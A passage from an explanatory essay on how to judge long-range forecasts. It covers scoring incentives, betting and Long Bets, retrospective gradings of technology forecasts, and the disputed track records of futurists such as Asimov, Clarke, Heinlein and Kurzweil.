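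Denrell and Fang tested their argument with two laboratory experiments and with forecasts of interest rates and inflation from the Wall Street Journal. The analyst who correctly predicted the largest number of unusual outcomes, six, had the worst record overall. His forecasts missed by 41.5% on average, compared with 17.4% for the other analysts (Denrell 2013, *"Experts" Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky*). Another analyst, Sung Won Sohn, correctly forecast high inflation after a jeans maker told him it couldn't keep up with demand for its $250 jeans. He had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55 in the two previous rounds.

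A reviewer at Daily Speculations, a blog about trading, objected that the forecasts covered only three years, from 2002 to 2005, and that he had never seen the measure of accuracy before. The worst analyst is also only a single case. Denrell goes too far when he says that successful bold predictions don't signal competence "at all", because whether they do depends on how many careful and wild forecasters there are and how often each makes bold calls. In the example above, a careful forecaster's crash warning is ten times as likely to be right as a wild one's, but an audience can tell the two forecasters apart only by counting their false alarms.

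Audiences seldom count false alarms, because they tend to ask who predicted an event only after something dramatic has happened. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) warns that this habit can discredit even the most skilful forecaster. Suppose a crash has a 5% chance each year, and one forecaster says 5% every year while another says 50%. Over many years the first has a Brier score of about 0.05 and the second 0.25, where lower is better. If people check only the crash years, the first scores 0.90 and the second still scores 0.25, so the worse forecaster looks much better. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) points out that a forecaster who knows this has a reason to exaggerate the danger. Someone who warns of a disaster without giving a date is protected in the same way for life, because no uneventful year can prove the warning wrong.

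### Why money doesn't correct distant forecasts

Hanson's remedy is betting, which makes both sides define the disagreement and leaves a record of who was right. In a market with many traders, anyone who sees a wrong price can profit by correcting it. But the profit shrinks quickly as the horizon lengthens.

At 5% interest, $100 due in thirty years is worth 100 / 1.05³⁰, or about $23, today. Suppose an exchange that pays no interest on traders' money lists a contract that pays $100 in thirty years if some event happens. The contract costs $40, which implies a 40% chance. Carla is certain the event won't happen. She can bet against it by paying $60 for the opposite contract, which pays $100 if she is right. But that $100 is worth only about $23 to her today, so she would do better to leave her $60 in the bank. She would gain by betting against the event only if the first contract cost more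 than about $77, because the opposite contract would then cost less than $23.

If Carla thought the event had a 50% chance, she would have no reason to trade at any price between about $12 and $88. For a contract due in one year, that range would be only about $48 to $52. A thirty-year price on such an exchange can therefore be far off without anyone gaining by correcting it.

An exchange can fix much of this by investing the stakes and paying out the growth, but the reward is still small. If the price implies a 20% chance and the true chance is 40%, someone who buys can expect to double their money relative to an ordinary investment. If ordinary investments return 5% a year, doubling that money over thirty years raises the average return to only about 7.5% a year. A 2.3% chance each year that the exchange would collapse without paying would cancel the advantage, and few betting exchanges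 have lasted thirty years. Markets on distant questions need some other way to reward accuracy, such as paying traders before the outcome is known.

### Long Bets

In 1995 the technology writer Kevin Kelly bet $1,000 against Kirkpatrick Sale, a critic of technology who expected civilization to collapse. Kelly writes in *A Brief History of Betting on the Future* that Sale would win if by 2020 the world suffered a currency collapse, serious warfare between rich and poor, and environmental damage that left whole continents unlivable. Kelly thought the bet forced them both to refine their beliefs and put their reputations at risk. When the bet came due, the editor they had chosen as judge ruled narrowly for Kelly, and Sale refused to accept the verdict.

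The Long Now Foundation, which promotes long-term thinking, started the site Long Bets in 2002 to encourage this kind of accountability. According to its *12 long bets and predictions about 02020*, predictors must give their name, an argument and some money, and the site keeps a permanent public record. Anyone who disagrees can challenge a prediction and turn it into a bet, and the winnings go to charity.

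Its best-known bet shows that the idea can work. In 2008 Warren Buffett bet that a fund tracking the S&P 500 share index would beat five funds of hedge funds over ten years. According to Buffett's 2017 letter to shareholders, the index fund gained 126% and the best of the five gained 88%. To deal with the problem of interest, each side had paid about $318,000 for bonds that would be worth $500,000 at the end. They later moved the money into shares, and the charity Buffett had chosen received $2.2 million. But few bettors have that much money, and most questions don't have an answer that anybody can look up.

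The rest of Long Bets' record is modest. The Long Now Foundation's *Long Bets 02013 update* (2013) announced verdicts on three bets, about Russia's software industry, the distance Americans drive and the way the United States elects its president. Because predictions need to run for only two years, many fall well short of long range. *Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity*, an analysis on gwern.net, found that people add only a few predictions each year, many of them clearly unserious.

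Some of the rules also limit what Long Bets can do. All bets are at even odds, so someone who gives a catastrophe a 10% chance can't bet against someone who gives it 1%, because both would want to bet on "no". Half of the investment growth pays the foundation's administrative costs, as Baer, Baker and colleagues (2002) explain in *Wanna Bet*. If the investments grew by 5% a year and the foundation took its half annually, the stakes would roughly double in thirty years instead of quadrupling. The winner receives no money, so the main reward is being publicly right. That appeals to people who already want others to hold them accountable, but it gives everyone else little reason to take part.

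### Do people choose convenient dates?

A forecaster may also have a personal stake in the date. The computer scientist Pattie Maes noticed that colleagues who expected people to upload their minds into computers tended to predict it for about the time they themselves would turn 70. Kelly later named the pattern the Maes-Garreau law, after Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau. Under this law, people predict that wonderful technologies will arrive just before it is too late for them to live to enjoy them.

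In *How We're Predicting AI* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala tested whether people tend to predict that human-level AI will arrive around the end of their own lives. They used a collection of 95 dated predictions and, where they could, compared the predicted date with the year in which the predictor could expect to die. Only about a fifth of these predictions fell within five years of the expected death, so the pattern did not hold. If it had, a 30-year-old who expected to live to 80 would have put AI about fifty years away, and a 60-year-old about twenty. Instead, experts and non-experts alike most often predicted that AI was 15 to 25 years away.

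Armstrong and Sotala's data count against wishful thinking about one's own lifespan, at least for AI, but predictors may still have chosen convenient dates. Futurists have long been suspected of choosing dates that suit their careers, and twenty years is close enough to interest an audience or a funder and far enough away to be safe. The dates could also cluster there if everyone were honest, because people who think AI is a century away have less reason to publish a date, which would make the published dates too early on average. The data can't distinguish between these two explanations.

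### The pull towards easy questions

Scoring forecasts removes some of these temptations but creates a new one, to pick easy questions. Even a proper scoring rule doesn't encourage forecasters to choose questions worth answering. Anyone can earn an excellent Brier score by forecasting near-certain events, so a forecaster who wants to look good can stick to those and tell people only what they already know.

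People who write forecasting questions also prefer ones that settle cleanly, because disputes take time and annoy the forecasters. "Will this share close above $200 on 31 December?" is easy to settle. "Will democracy be weaker in 2050?" matters more but needs pages of definitions, so a question-writer may replace it with one about voter turnout, which strangers can check. But turnout could rise while a government jails its opponents, and an accurate turnout forecast would then mislead anyone who treated it as a forecast about democracy.

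A judge can leave out trivial questions, as Greenberg and M. did when they excluded things that almost everyone would predict or that Musk could easily bring about himself, but every exclusion changes the score. The economist Bryan Caplan makes this complaint about Tetlock's research in Bet On It's *Tackling Tetlock*. Tetlock avoided questions that experts would find dumb, so his experts couldn't get credit for the many things they know and the public doesn't. A doctor graded only on baffling cases would look barely competent. Caplan accepts that experts are overconfident on the hard questions, but thinks Tetlock's results are weak evidence about experts in general.

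Giving all forecasters the same questions and scoring their answers against a baseline works better. If the baseline is 99%, a forecaster gains almost nothing by agreeing with it. Bets have a similar safeguard, since nobody will bet against a certainty.

But neither method makes distant questions more attractive to forecasters. In thirty years, a forecaster can complete thirty rounds of one-year questions or one round of thirty-year questions. Someone who starts at 25 and wants a reputation by 40 will choose the one-year questions, even if the thirty-year ones matter far more.

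## How accurate were published technology forecasts for twenty or thirty years ahead?

A few researchers have taken collections of old technology forecasts and graded as many as they could. Their estimates of the share of long-range forecasts that came true are 14%, 35%, 45%, 70% and 76%. Some collections were probably more accurate than others, but the researchers also used very different definitions of a correct forecast.

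### Did it happen at all?

In 1967 Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist turned futurist, and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which lists 100 technical innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002) had a panel grade the list for *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* The panel judged fewer than half of the forecasts "good and timely".

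*Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser, 2016) puts the share of accurate forecasts at about 45%. Eight judges separately rated each forecast as 1 (remarkable and came true), 2 (good and came true), 3 (might still happen), 4 (wrong) or 5 ("What were they thinking?"). A forecast counted as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower. The best-rated forecasts included cheap worldwide communication, widespread business use of computers and satellite broadcasts to homes. The worst included human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining.

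This scale mixes up whether an innovation arrived with how impressive the forecast was. If five judges give a forecast a 2 and three give it a 3, its average is about 2.4, so it fails even though most of the panel thought it had come true. The judges also differed greatly over how many of the 100 innovations had happened, which isn't surprising given wording as vague as "New techniques for keeping physically fit".

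The largest of these collections by far comes from Japan, where the government has run a Delphi survey of experts about every five years since 1971. Each survey looks some thirty years ahead, and the government later checks the forecasts. *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?* (Yokoo, 2011) reports that expert panels working on the ninth survey graded the first five, which had 4,320 topics in total. They judged that about 70% had come true at least in part.

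The words "at least in part" matter a lot here. 未来工学研究所 (the Institute for Future Engineering), in *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey* (2011), gives the verdicts on each survey after about twenty years:

| Survey | Year of grading | Fully realised | Partly realised | Not realised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 1989 | 28% | 36% | 36% |
| 1977 | 1994 | 21% | 63% | 16% |
| 1982 | 1999 | 20% | 51% | 29% |
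| 1987 | 2004 | 16% | 55% | 29% |
| 1992 | 2009 | 10% | 58% | 32% |

By 2009, 68% of the topics in the 1992 survey had come true if partly realized ones are counted, but only 10% had fully come true. The institute notes that later surveys asked more often about the widespread use of a technology, which depends on society and is hard to judge, so graders often chose "partly". The later surveys also had fewer easy questions. Topics that the experts expected to be realized soon made up 24% of the first survey but only 2% of the fifth.

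Some of the partial marks look generous. Yokoo lists 13 topics from the 1992 survey that graders thought had partly come true more than five years early. They include human efforts helping to balance the earth's heat budget and researchers developing artificial intelligence that mimics the brain's thought process. The graders gave both partial credit in 2009, but a stricter panel could have failed them.

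The panels didn't compare the predicted years with the actual ones, because it is often hard to say when something came true. A topic that experts expected to arrive in 1987 would still count if it arrived in 2005. But late arrival is one of the main ways that technology forecasts go wrong. In the 1977 survey, experts expected a practical way to stop cancers from spreading by 1993. The next three surveys each included the question in two fields, and the answers moved to 1999 and 2003, then 2002 and 2005, then 2007 and 2011. In the ninth survey, published in 2010, experts expected researchers to establish the technique by 2023 and doctors to be using it generally by 2032. In each of these surveys, the expected dates were between 13 and 22 years away.

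In its *Survey on the status of realization of future science and technology* (2023), the institute graded 1,596 topics, most of them from the sixth and seventh surveys, and again found that about 70% had come true at least in part. The sample included 147 topics from the fifth survey that earlier graders had judged unrealized, which probably lowered the result. But graders could give partial credit to an unclearly defined topic if it had happened to some degree.

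### Did it happen on time?

*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) used a stricter test. It graded about 300 forecasts and counted one as correct only if the event happened within 30% of the forecast's horizon on either side of the predicted date. For example, a forecast made in 1990 for 2000 was correct if the event happened between 1997 and 2003. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) reports that 38–39% of these forecasts were correct when they looked up to ten years ahead, and 14% when they looked further. But the 2013 study had removed forecasts of more than 20 years as outliers, so the 14% is weak evidence about forecasts for twenty or thirty years ahead.

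Open Philanthropy then commissioned a second study, *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins 2018), which covered longer horizons and more subjects. It drew 761 gradable forecasts from 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000 by bodies such as NASA, the United Nations and RAND. Researchers could establish the outcomes of 435. By the same 30% rule, 152 of these (35%) were hits. Among the 128 forecasts about technology, the rate was 37%.

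The 326 forecasts without a verdict could change this result a lot. The overall hit rate would be 20% if all of them were misses and 63% if all were hits. The true rate is presumably somewhere in the middle, but forecasts that are hard to check may well have a different hit rate from those that are easy to check.

The 30% rule also allows a ten-year forecast to be off by three years and a thirty-year forecast by nine. Mullins found hit rates of 34% for ten-year forecasts, 33% for 11 to 20 years and 36% beyond that, but the longer forecasts needed less precision to count as hits.

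### Does a working example exist?

Kott and Perconti, who worked at the US Army Research Laboratory, found the highest hit rate, an average score of 0.76 out of 1. They extracted 81 forecasts about military technology in 2020 from five sources from around the 1990s, including a magazine article, a think-tank report and a novel. Ten senior Army scientists graded the forecasts in their own fields on a scale from 0 for not true at all to 1 for entirely true. When the graders disagreed, Kott and Perconti chose the prevailing view, giving extra weight to those who knew the field best.

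The judges counted a technology as fully available if any technologically developed country had a prototype that had passed its tests, a version on sale or an experimental version in use. Kott and Perconti chose this rule because armies often don't deploy a new weapon until they need it, so counting deployed weapons would partly measure politics. The rule is reasonable, but forecasts can meet it much more easily than they could meet a requirement of widespread use. The paper also appeared two years before the forecasts came due, so the judges had to guess what would exist in 2020.

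The list includes forecasts that contradict each other. One source predicted that no ground or air platforms would have laser weapons, while two others predicted a combat aircraft with a laser that could destroy another aircraft. A similar pair disagrees about electromagnetic guns. When two forecasts contradict each other, one will usually be right, even if neither forecaster knows anything about the subject.

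Kott and Perconti also report that 89% of the forecasts pointed to a field where researchers had made significant advances and were still active. That might reassure someone who manages a research budget, but it doesn't measure whether the forecasts came true. A forecast from 1960 that fusion power would arrive by 2000 would arguably count toward the 89%, even though it was wrong.

### Seven obstacles

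When Muehlhauser reviewed this literature for Open Philanthropy, he concluded that it was hard to learn much from it. He gives seven reasons, which these gradings illustrate well:

1. Many forecasts are too vague. The RAND panel of 1964 expected "general immunization" against bacterial and viral diseases. Vaccines against some of each had existed since the early 1900s, so Mullins's researchers assumed that they were misreading the forecast.
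2. The data may be missing. A 1980 forecast said that 400 cities would have more than a million people by 2000. The graders found two sources, but neither had a figure for 2000 itself, so they had to guess from other years.
3. Forecasters rarely give probabilities. Some of the military authors said only that a technology was possible if research went well. Kott and Perconti turned such statements into flat claims that it would be available by 2020.
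4. There is usually no baseline. Nobody in 1967 seems to have asked a group of educated people which of Kahn and Wiener's 100 innovations they expected, so we can't tell how many were obvious.
5. Forecasters have little incentive to be accurate. Muehlhauser found no sign that anyone connected with the most prominent long-range studies had planned to check them. Japan's surveys are a partial exception. Outsiders can supply some of the missing pressure, which is the aim of Funk (2017), in *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability*, a study of the magazine MIT Technology Review.
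6. It is hard to tell what made a forecast accurate. Almost all of the expert-opinion forecasts in Mullins's sample came from the 1964 RAND report. Their low hit rate could be due to the method, the period or those particular experts.
7. The results may not apply elsewhere. Muehlhauser's colleagues write their forecasts quickly while deciding on a grant, often about things that have never happened before. The record of Army officers and think tanks on guided weapons may tell them little about their own accuracy.

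Two gradings of forecasts from *The Year 2000* produced different hit rates. Mullins counted 12 of 32 forecasts as hits, or 38%, compared with about 45% for the list that Albright's panel graded. The gradings used different samples and defined a hit differently, so the results don't contradict each other.

### How good is 45%?

A hit rate of 45% sounds mediocre, but whether it is depends on what the forecasters claimed and how likely the events were.

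Kahn and Wiener seem to have been confident in their list of 100 innovations. They wrote that for each one, one could find a responsible opinion that it was very likely by 2000, and that they "would probably agree with about 90-95 per cent of these estimates". Muehlhauser takes this to mean that they expected 90 to 95 of the 100 to happen. He admits that they could have meant something weaker, but points to the book's second list, of 25 "less likely" innovations. Kahn and Wiener described these as even bets, give or take a factor of five, which implies probabilities between 17% and 83%. If they considered the innovations on the first list more likely than that, they must have given each of them more than 83%.

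If they gave every item a 90% chance and 45% came true, their Brier score was 0.45 × 0.1² + 0.55 × 0.9², or 0.45. Giving every item 50% would have produced a better score of about 0.25. Even if they meant only 65%, they would have scored 0.29. They were overconfident on either reading, and far more so on the more natural one, 90%.

If someone in 1967 had listed 1,000 equally ambitious ideas, including Kahn and Wiener's 100, and 100 of the 1,000 had come true by 2000, picking 100 at random would have produced ten hits on average. Kahn and Wiener's list would have contained 45, nearly half of the ideas that came true. A government deciding which research to fund would have found their list valuable, despite their inflated confidence. But if 500 of the 1,000 had come true, random picking would have produced 50 hits on average, five more than Kahn and Wiener had.

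Nobody knows which of these is closer to the truth, because nobody made the longer list. Some items were easier than others. Engineers in 1967 already had lasers and business computers and only had to find more uses for them, whereas nobody knew how to make a person hibernate.

### Comparing forecasters with a random guess

Both Mullins and Fye and colleagues tried to make up for the missing baseline by comparing forecasters with a random guesser. Mullins's guesser picks a horizon of between 1 and 36 years at random, and the event happens at a random moment within 59 years. Mullins got 59 by adding the longest forecast (36 years) to the largest error left in the sample (23 years). The guesser's average horizon is 18.5 years, and allowing 30% of that on either side makes a window of about 11 years. The event has a 19% chance of falling within that window (11 years out of 59), though Mullins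 calculated 21%.

Mullins concluded that every forecasting method was more accurate than an uninformed guess. But forecasts from expert opinion were right only 17% of the time in this comparison (10 out of 58), below the 21% for guessing. Mullins tested whether each method was clearly worse than guessing and counted it as better if it wasn't, but a method that isn't clearly worse may still be no better.

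The other methods with reasonably large samples did beat 21%. The weakest was scenario-building, with 40 hits in 128 forecasts. Guessing with a 21% chance of success would produce about 27 hits, with a standard deviation of 4.6, so the scenarios did nearly three standard deviations better. This would be persuasive evidence that they beat guessing if 21% were the right baseline.

The right figure for the guesser's score is hard to determine. Mullins's guesser could pick horizons of one to nine years, although every forecast in the sample looked at least ten years ahead. These short horizons have narrow windows, which lowers the guesser's score. With horizons of 10 to 36 years, the rough calculation gives 23% instead of 19%. On the other hand, the 59-year span assumes that everything the forecasters mentioned eventually happened. A 100-year span would lower the score to 11%, and the score would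 be zero for something that never happens.

Muehlhauser doesn't find these comparisons convincing, because many of the forecasts weren't about when something would first happen. One said that fusion would not be a significant source of energy in 2000, and another that the world would have fewer than seven billion people that year. Forecasts like these can't really be compared with dates picked at random.

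Grading every forecast as a prediction of a date also produced some odd misses. In 1978 a forecaster said that 55.2% of Canadian women aged 15 to 64 would have jobs in 1990. The true figure was 58.5%, which most people would call close. But the forecast counted as a miss because the rate had first reached 55% in 1985, five years early, and the rule allowed an error of only 3.6 years. A 1975 forecast described the antennas that three deep-space stations would have in 1985. The graders marked it wrong by 13 years because the stations already had those antennas in 1972.

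Muehlhauser suggests two better baselines: a poll of educated people at the time of the forecast and a straight-line continuation of the existing trend. It is too late to run the polls, but someone could still extend the trend in Canadian women's employment up to 1978 forward to 1990 and check whether the forecaster did better.

### Computing did better than other fields

In most of these gradings, forecasts about information technology were more accurate than forecasts about other fields. About 80% of Kahn and Wiener's forecasts about computers and communication were right, while no other field did better than about 50%. Fye and colleagues found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than those about other technologies. In Kott and Perconti's sample, forecasts about sensing, communicating and processing information scored 0.87 on average, and those about weapons, vehicles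 and armour scored 0.65. In Japan, information technology had a high share of fully realised topics, while transport and energy did badly.

The graders used different rules and assessed forecasts from different decades and at least two countries, so this pattern is probably real. The size of the gap is less certain. Kott and Perconti's comparison is strongly significant (p = 0.004) if a score of 0.5 counts as a hit, but less so (p = 0.035) if it counts as a miss.

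Albright's explanation is that computers were already getting steadily cheaper and more powerful in 1967, so forecasters could see where the trend was heading. Fye and colleagues found nothing in their data to explain the pattern, and Kott and Perconti call the reasons "far from obvious".

Computing forecasts may also have scored better because computing made enormous progress. Nearly all the forecasts in these collections are predictions that some technology will arrive. People who say "yes" to everything will look best in whichever field progresses most, just as Brooks's "no earlier than" forecasts look best in fields that stall. Optimists about computing were often right, but that doesn't show that they understood it better than other people understood energy or transport. To test that, graders would need forecasts of what computers would not be able to do, and the collections contain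 few of those.

A hit rate also leaves out inventions that nobody forecast, which Kott and Perconti consider perhaps the most serious weakness of this kind of study. An army can lose a war to a weapon its forecasters never mentioned, even if everything they did mention came true. A grading that ignores dates also counts a forecast as a success when the predicted date was much too late. Japan's sixth survey asked experts when scientists would be able to clone livestock from ordinary body cells, and they said 2015. In February 1997, shortly after they answered, Scottish scientists announced that they had cloned Dolly the sheep.

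### Trends and expert opinion

Fye and colleagues found that quantitative methods were more accurate than qualitative ones, and Mullins's results seem to agree:

| Method | Hit rate | Hits | Source documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantitative trends | 48% | 38 of 80 | 3 |
| Qualitative trends | 41% | 15 of 37 | 1 |
| Models | 38% | 41 of 109 | 5 |
| Scenarios and games | 30% | 40 of 133 | 4 |
| Expert opinion | 16% | 10 of 61 | 1 |

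The gap between quantitative trends and expert opinion is far too large to be chance if each forecast is independent evidence. But the last column shows how few documents these rates are based on. Half of the quantitative hits came from a single NASA report, *Outlook for Space*, which got 19 out of 28 forecasts right. The other two quantitative documents, a United Nations report on urban and rural population and one on agriculture, got 19 out of 50 right, or 38%, the same rate as the models. NASA's forecasters may have done well because they used trends, because they knew a lot about space technology, or because NASA itself would decide whether to build some of the things they forecast.

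The subjects were different as well. The RAND panel tried to forecast things like personality-control drugs, while the UN's demographers were extending population figures. In Mullins's sample, 41% of the population forecasts were right, compared with 19% of the economic ones (17 of 91), and more than half of the economic forecasts came from scenarios. So it's hard to tell whether scenarios did badly because they are a poor method or because people used them on a difficult subject.

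Fye and colleagues also found that the events experts forecast were the most likely to happen eventually, while quantitative methods were best at getting the date right. They suggested asking experts whether something will happen and using trends to work out when. Mullins's data don't support relying on experts for the first question. Even allowing for date errors of up to 23 years, only about a third of the events in the expert forecasts had happened by the time of grading, compared with two-thirds of those in the quantitative forecasts.

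## How have well-known futurists scored, and why do graders disagree?

Most of the forecasts in those collections came from panels, agencies and think tanks, but the best-known futurists are individual writers. Graders have also scored some of these writers, and disagree even more widely about them. Published scores for Ray Kurzweil range from about 3% to 94%.

### Three science fiction writers

Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, wanted to know how well thoughtful people had predicted technology when they hadn't been selected for being right. He asked the research firm Arb to grade predictions by the "Big Three" of mid-20th-century science fiction, Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He had vaguely remembered the phrase and looked up who they were. All three were famous for their stories, and Arb graded only their nonfiction. Karnofsky reported the results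 in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (2022).

Arb gathered 475 files of books, essays and interviews, about a third of the three men's nonfiction. Its researchers searched the text for phrases that suggested predictions and checked the results by hand. They worked with contractors to score each prediction as right, wrong or ambiguous (which included near misses). They also rated each prediction's difficulty from 1 (generally known at the time) through 3 (speculative but in line with a trend) to 5 (prescient, with no trend to go on). Most predictions had no clear date, so Arb usually gave them the average time horizon of the same author's dated predictions.

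These are the results for horizons of thirty years or more:

| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous | Hit rate without ambiguous cases | Hit rate if ambiguous cases count as misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

In 1964, Asimov correctly predicted that by 2014 "only unmanned ships will have landed on Mars", with a crewed expedition in the works. He also predicted, wrongly, that ground vehicles would increasingly travel "a foot or two off the ground".

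Karnofsky calls this record "fine". He found Asimov impressive and Clarke fairly solid, but thought Heinlein did badly. Heinlein predicted both that people would have conquered the common cold and that they would still be looking for a cure. Karnofsky admits that he has no benchmark for "fine" and that others could read the same predictions and disagree.

Arb also rated how difficult the predictions were, but the difficult ones came true almost as often as the easier ones. Across the three writers, 25 of the 62 predictions rated 4 or 5 came true (40%), compared with 146 of the other 327 (45%). Predictions that went against what people expected should fail much more often than safe ones. Perhaps these writers were good at seeing what others missed, though Heinlein got only one of his 17 difficult predictions right. Or hindsight may have skewed the ratings, since the raters could know how things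 had turned out, and a bold prediction looks more prescient if it came true.

The choice of writers may also be biased. Science fiction may go out of print if the future it depicts soon looks ridiculous, so the writers who became the Big Three could have been better futurists than most of their rivals.

Karnofsky argues that advanced AI could make this the most important century for humanity. He commissioned the study because critics had told him that nobody can say anything useful about such things so far ahead. He replies that today's AI forecasters have put in far more work than the Big Three, who gave no probabilities and little reasoning. He also thinks the claim deserves attention even if we can't tell whether it is like Asimov's predictions, which were right about half the time, or Heinlein's, which were "basically crap". If the two are equally likely, and we use Heinlein's 6% success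 rate on difficult predictions, the claim has about a 28% chance of being true, which would be more than enough to justify attention to something so important.

A futurist's hit rate across a mix of predictions isn't the probability that any particular one is right. Karnofsky says that many of Clarke's correct predictions were that progress wouldn't be too exciting, and that some of Heinlein's were obvious, such as that there would be no time travel. A futurist could get half of such a mix right and still nearly always be wrong when predicting that a technology will transform the world.

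### Futurists from Wikipedia's list

Dan Luu, a software engineer, reached a much bleaker conclusion in 2022. He took his futurists from Wikipedia's list of well-known ones so that his opinion of their records wouldn't affect the choice. He couldn't score several because their predictions were too vague or too far in the future. Among those with enough scorable predictions, the business speaker Patrick Dixon got 10% right, Kurzweil 7% and the physicist Michio Kaku 3%. Kaku's score covers only the first part of his 1997 book *Visions*, because Luu didn't finish it.

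Luu blames a shallow understanding of the subjects and too much faith in a few big ideas, especially exponential growth. Dixon, for example, saw in 1998 that phone lines were getting cheaper and concluded that homes would have a huge number of them by 2005. He was roughly right about the price. He also expected mobile phones to spread, but didn't work out how that would affect demand for extra lines.

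Luu also looked at people who had done better. The programmer Steve Yegge got about half of his nine predictions from 2004 right. Microsoft's leaders in the 1990s, including Bill Gates, gave no dates that Luu could score, but they foresaw in internal memos that the web browser would become a more important platform than any operating system. Luu thinks these people did well because they knew their field in detail and could see how a change in one part of it would affect the others. They also had better information. Luu joined Google in 2013 and says its internal data should have made the importance of mobile phones obvious by 2010, while some outside start-ups were still neglecting them in 2017.

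The economist Bryan Caplan had the best score, winning 23 out of 23 bets, mostly by betting against other people's unlikely claims. People can't use this method, or Brooks's "no earlier than" forecasts, to learn which big changes to expect.

Luu admits that he chose this successful group from memory, which could bias the comparison. People remember Gates's memos partly because they turned out to be right. A fair test of whether deep knowledge helps would require counting how many of the executives who knew as much as Gates were wrong. Luu himself mentions Steve Ballmer, Gates's successor at Microsoft, who wrongly said the iPhone had "no chance" of winning significant market share. The time horizons also differed, since Yegge was mostly looking five to ten years ahead and Kaku at least twenty. Knowing a subject well probably helps, but Luu's comparison can't show how much.

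Luu also thinks Karnofsky was too generous to the Big Three. He would count near misses as misses rather than leave them out. He would also have refused to grade some predictions that Arb marked as right, such as one that people "may well" use computers to the full to foster creativity, because a statement like that is true whatever happens. But he accepts that the three writers would score well above the futurists on his own list even if near misses counted against them.

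So part of the gap between the two studies reflects real differences in accuracy, and part comes from the grading. The studies graded different people, so it is hard to say how much comes from each. Kurzweil is a better test of how much grading matters, because several groups have graded him.

### Kurzweil's scores

Kurzweil is an inventor who believes that information technology improves exponentially, and therefore predictably. His 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* contains predictions for 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099.

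The 86% accuracy figure that Kurzweil's supporters cite is his own count. Kurzweil (2010), in *How My Predictions Are Faring*, marked 115 of his 147 predictions for 2009 as entirely correct, 12 as "essentially correct", 17 as partially correct and three as wrong. The first two groups make up 86%. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism*, he had earlier counted 108 predictions in the book they came from, and marked 89 as entirely correct and 13 as essentially correct, or 94% in total.

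Stuart Armstrong was not satisfied with the ratings he found online. For *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), he split Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 into 172 statements and asked volunteers to rate each from 1 (true) to 5 (false), with 3 for "cannot decide". Nine volunteers, recruited from the forum Less Wrong and a futurology group on Reddit, completed assessments. A second group, on a site called Youtopia, graded the statements separately and much more harshly. In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise with 105 statements about 2019 and 34 volunteers.

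| Grader | Predictions | What counts as right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 147 for 2009 | Entirely or essentially correct | 86% |
| Armstrong's volunteers | 172 for 2009 | True or weakly true | 42% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 172 for 2009 | True or weakly true | 30% |
| Armstrong's volunteers | 105 for 2019 | True or weakly true | About 24% |
| Luu | 59 for dates up to 2019 | True as written | 7% |

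The graders disagree partly because they used different lists. Kurzweil graded only his predictions for 2009, while Luu used a list from Wikipedia that also included many for 2019. The volunteers also gave the 2019 predictions worse grades. A few borderline cases can also change the score a lot in a list that short. Luu counted four hits out of 59, but says a reader could argue for seven out of 62, or 11%.

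Differences in how strictly graders read a prediction cause more of the disagreement. Kurzweil predicted that computers with high-resolution displays would come in sizes from rings, pins and credit cards up to thin books. He marked this as essentially correct, pointing to e-readers and to iPods not much larger than a credit card. Luu marked Wikipedia's version of the same prediction as false. That version joined the sizes with "and", so Luu required all of them, and he thought that only the book-sized computers had arrived.

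Kurzweil graded some of his own predictions very generously. He had predicted that people would typically have at least a dozen networked computers on and around their bodies. To get "close to a dozen", he imagined someone at a desk, counted the printer, the headset and the camera, and noted that many devices contain more than one computer. He had also predicted that personal computers would commonly be embedded in clothing and jewellery. He marked that correct, partly because people carry phones in their pockets and one company sells a jacket with 18 pockets for gadgets.

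He also gave himself credit for predictions he expected to come true within a year or two. He argued that the predictions were for decades, not single years, and that his critics had thought he was wrong by decades or centuries. He applied the same reasoning to his bet on Long Bets that by 2029 a computer will pass the Turing test by convincing judges it is human. If one passed in 2033, he wrote, he would lose the bet but his vision would still be "essentially correct".

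Allowing a forecast to be off by a few years isn't unreasonable. The 30% rule that Mullins used would give a ten-year forecast three years on either side. The allowance makes little difference here, because Kurzweil would still score 78% if he counted none of his 12 "essentially correct" predictions as correct. Most of the gap between his score and the volunteers' must come from differences in how they divided the book into predictions, how they read words like "common" and what they believed about the technology of 2009.

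The volunteers may have gotten some facts wrong. For example, a volunteer who had never heard of a product could mark a prediction as false even though the product was on sale. A commenter on Armstrong's post suggested showing the volunteers Kurzweil's evidence and seeing how many verdicts changed.

### Splitting predictions and adding up verdicts

How a grader divides a text into predictions can change the score, even if everyone agrees about what happened. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use in 2009, mainly for long-distance travel, and that local roads would still be mostly conventional. Armstrong counted these as two predictions. One of his graders marked the first false and the second true, which gives Kurzweil 50% for a passage whose only interesting claim was wrong.

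Splitting a forecast into separate predictions can also hurt a forecaster. If someone predicts a new device and three things people will do with it, and nobody invents the device, a grader could count one miss or four. Armstrong chose the harsher count in his instructions for *Assessing Kurzweil*. His example was a forecast that a terrorist attack on a certain day would kill 4,006 people. If no attack happens, the number of deaths counts as a second false prediction.

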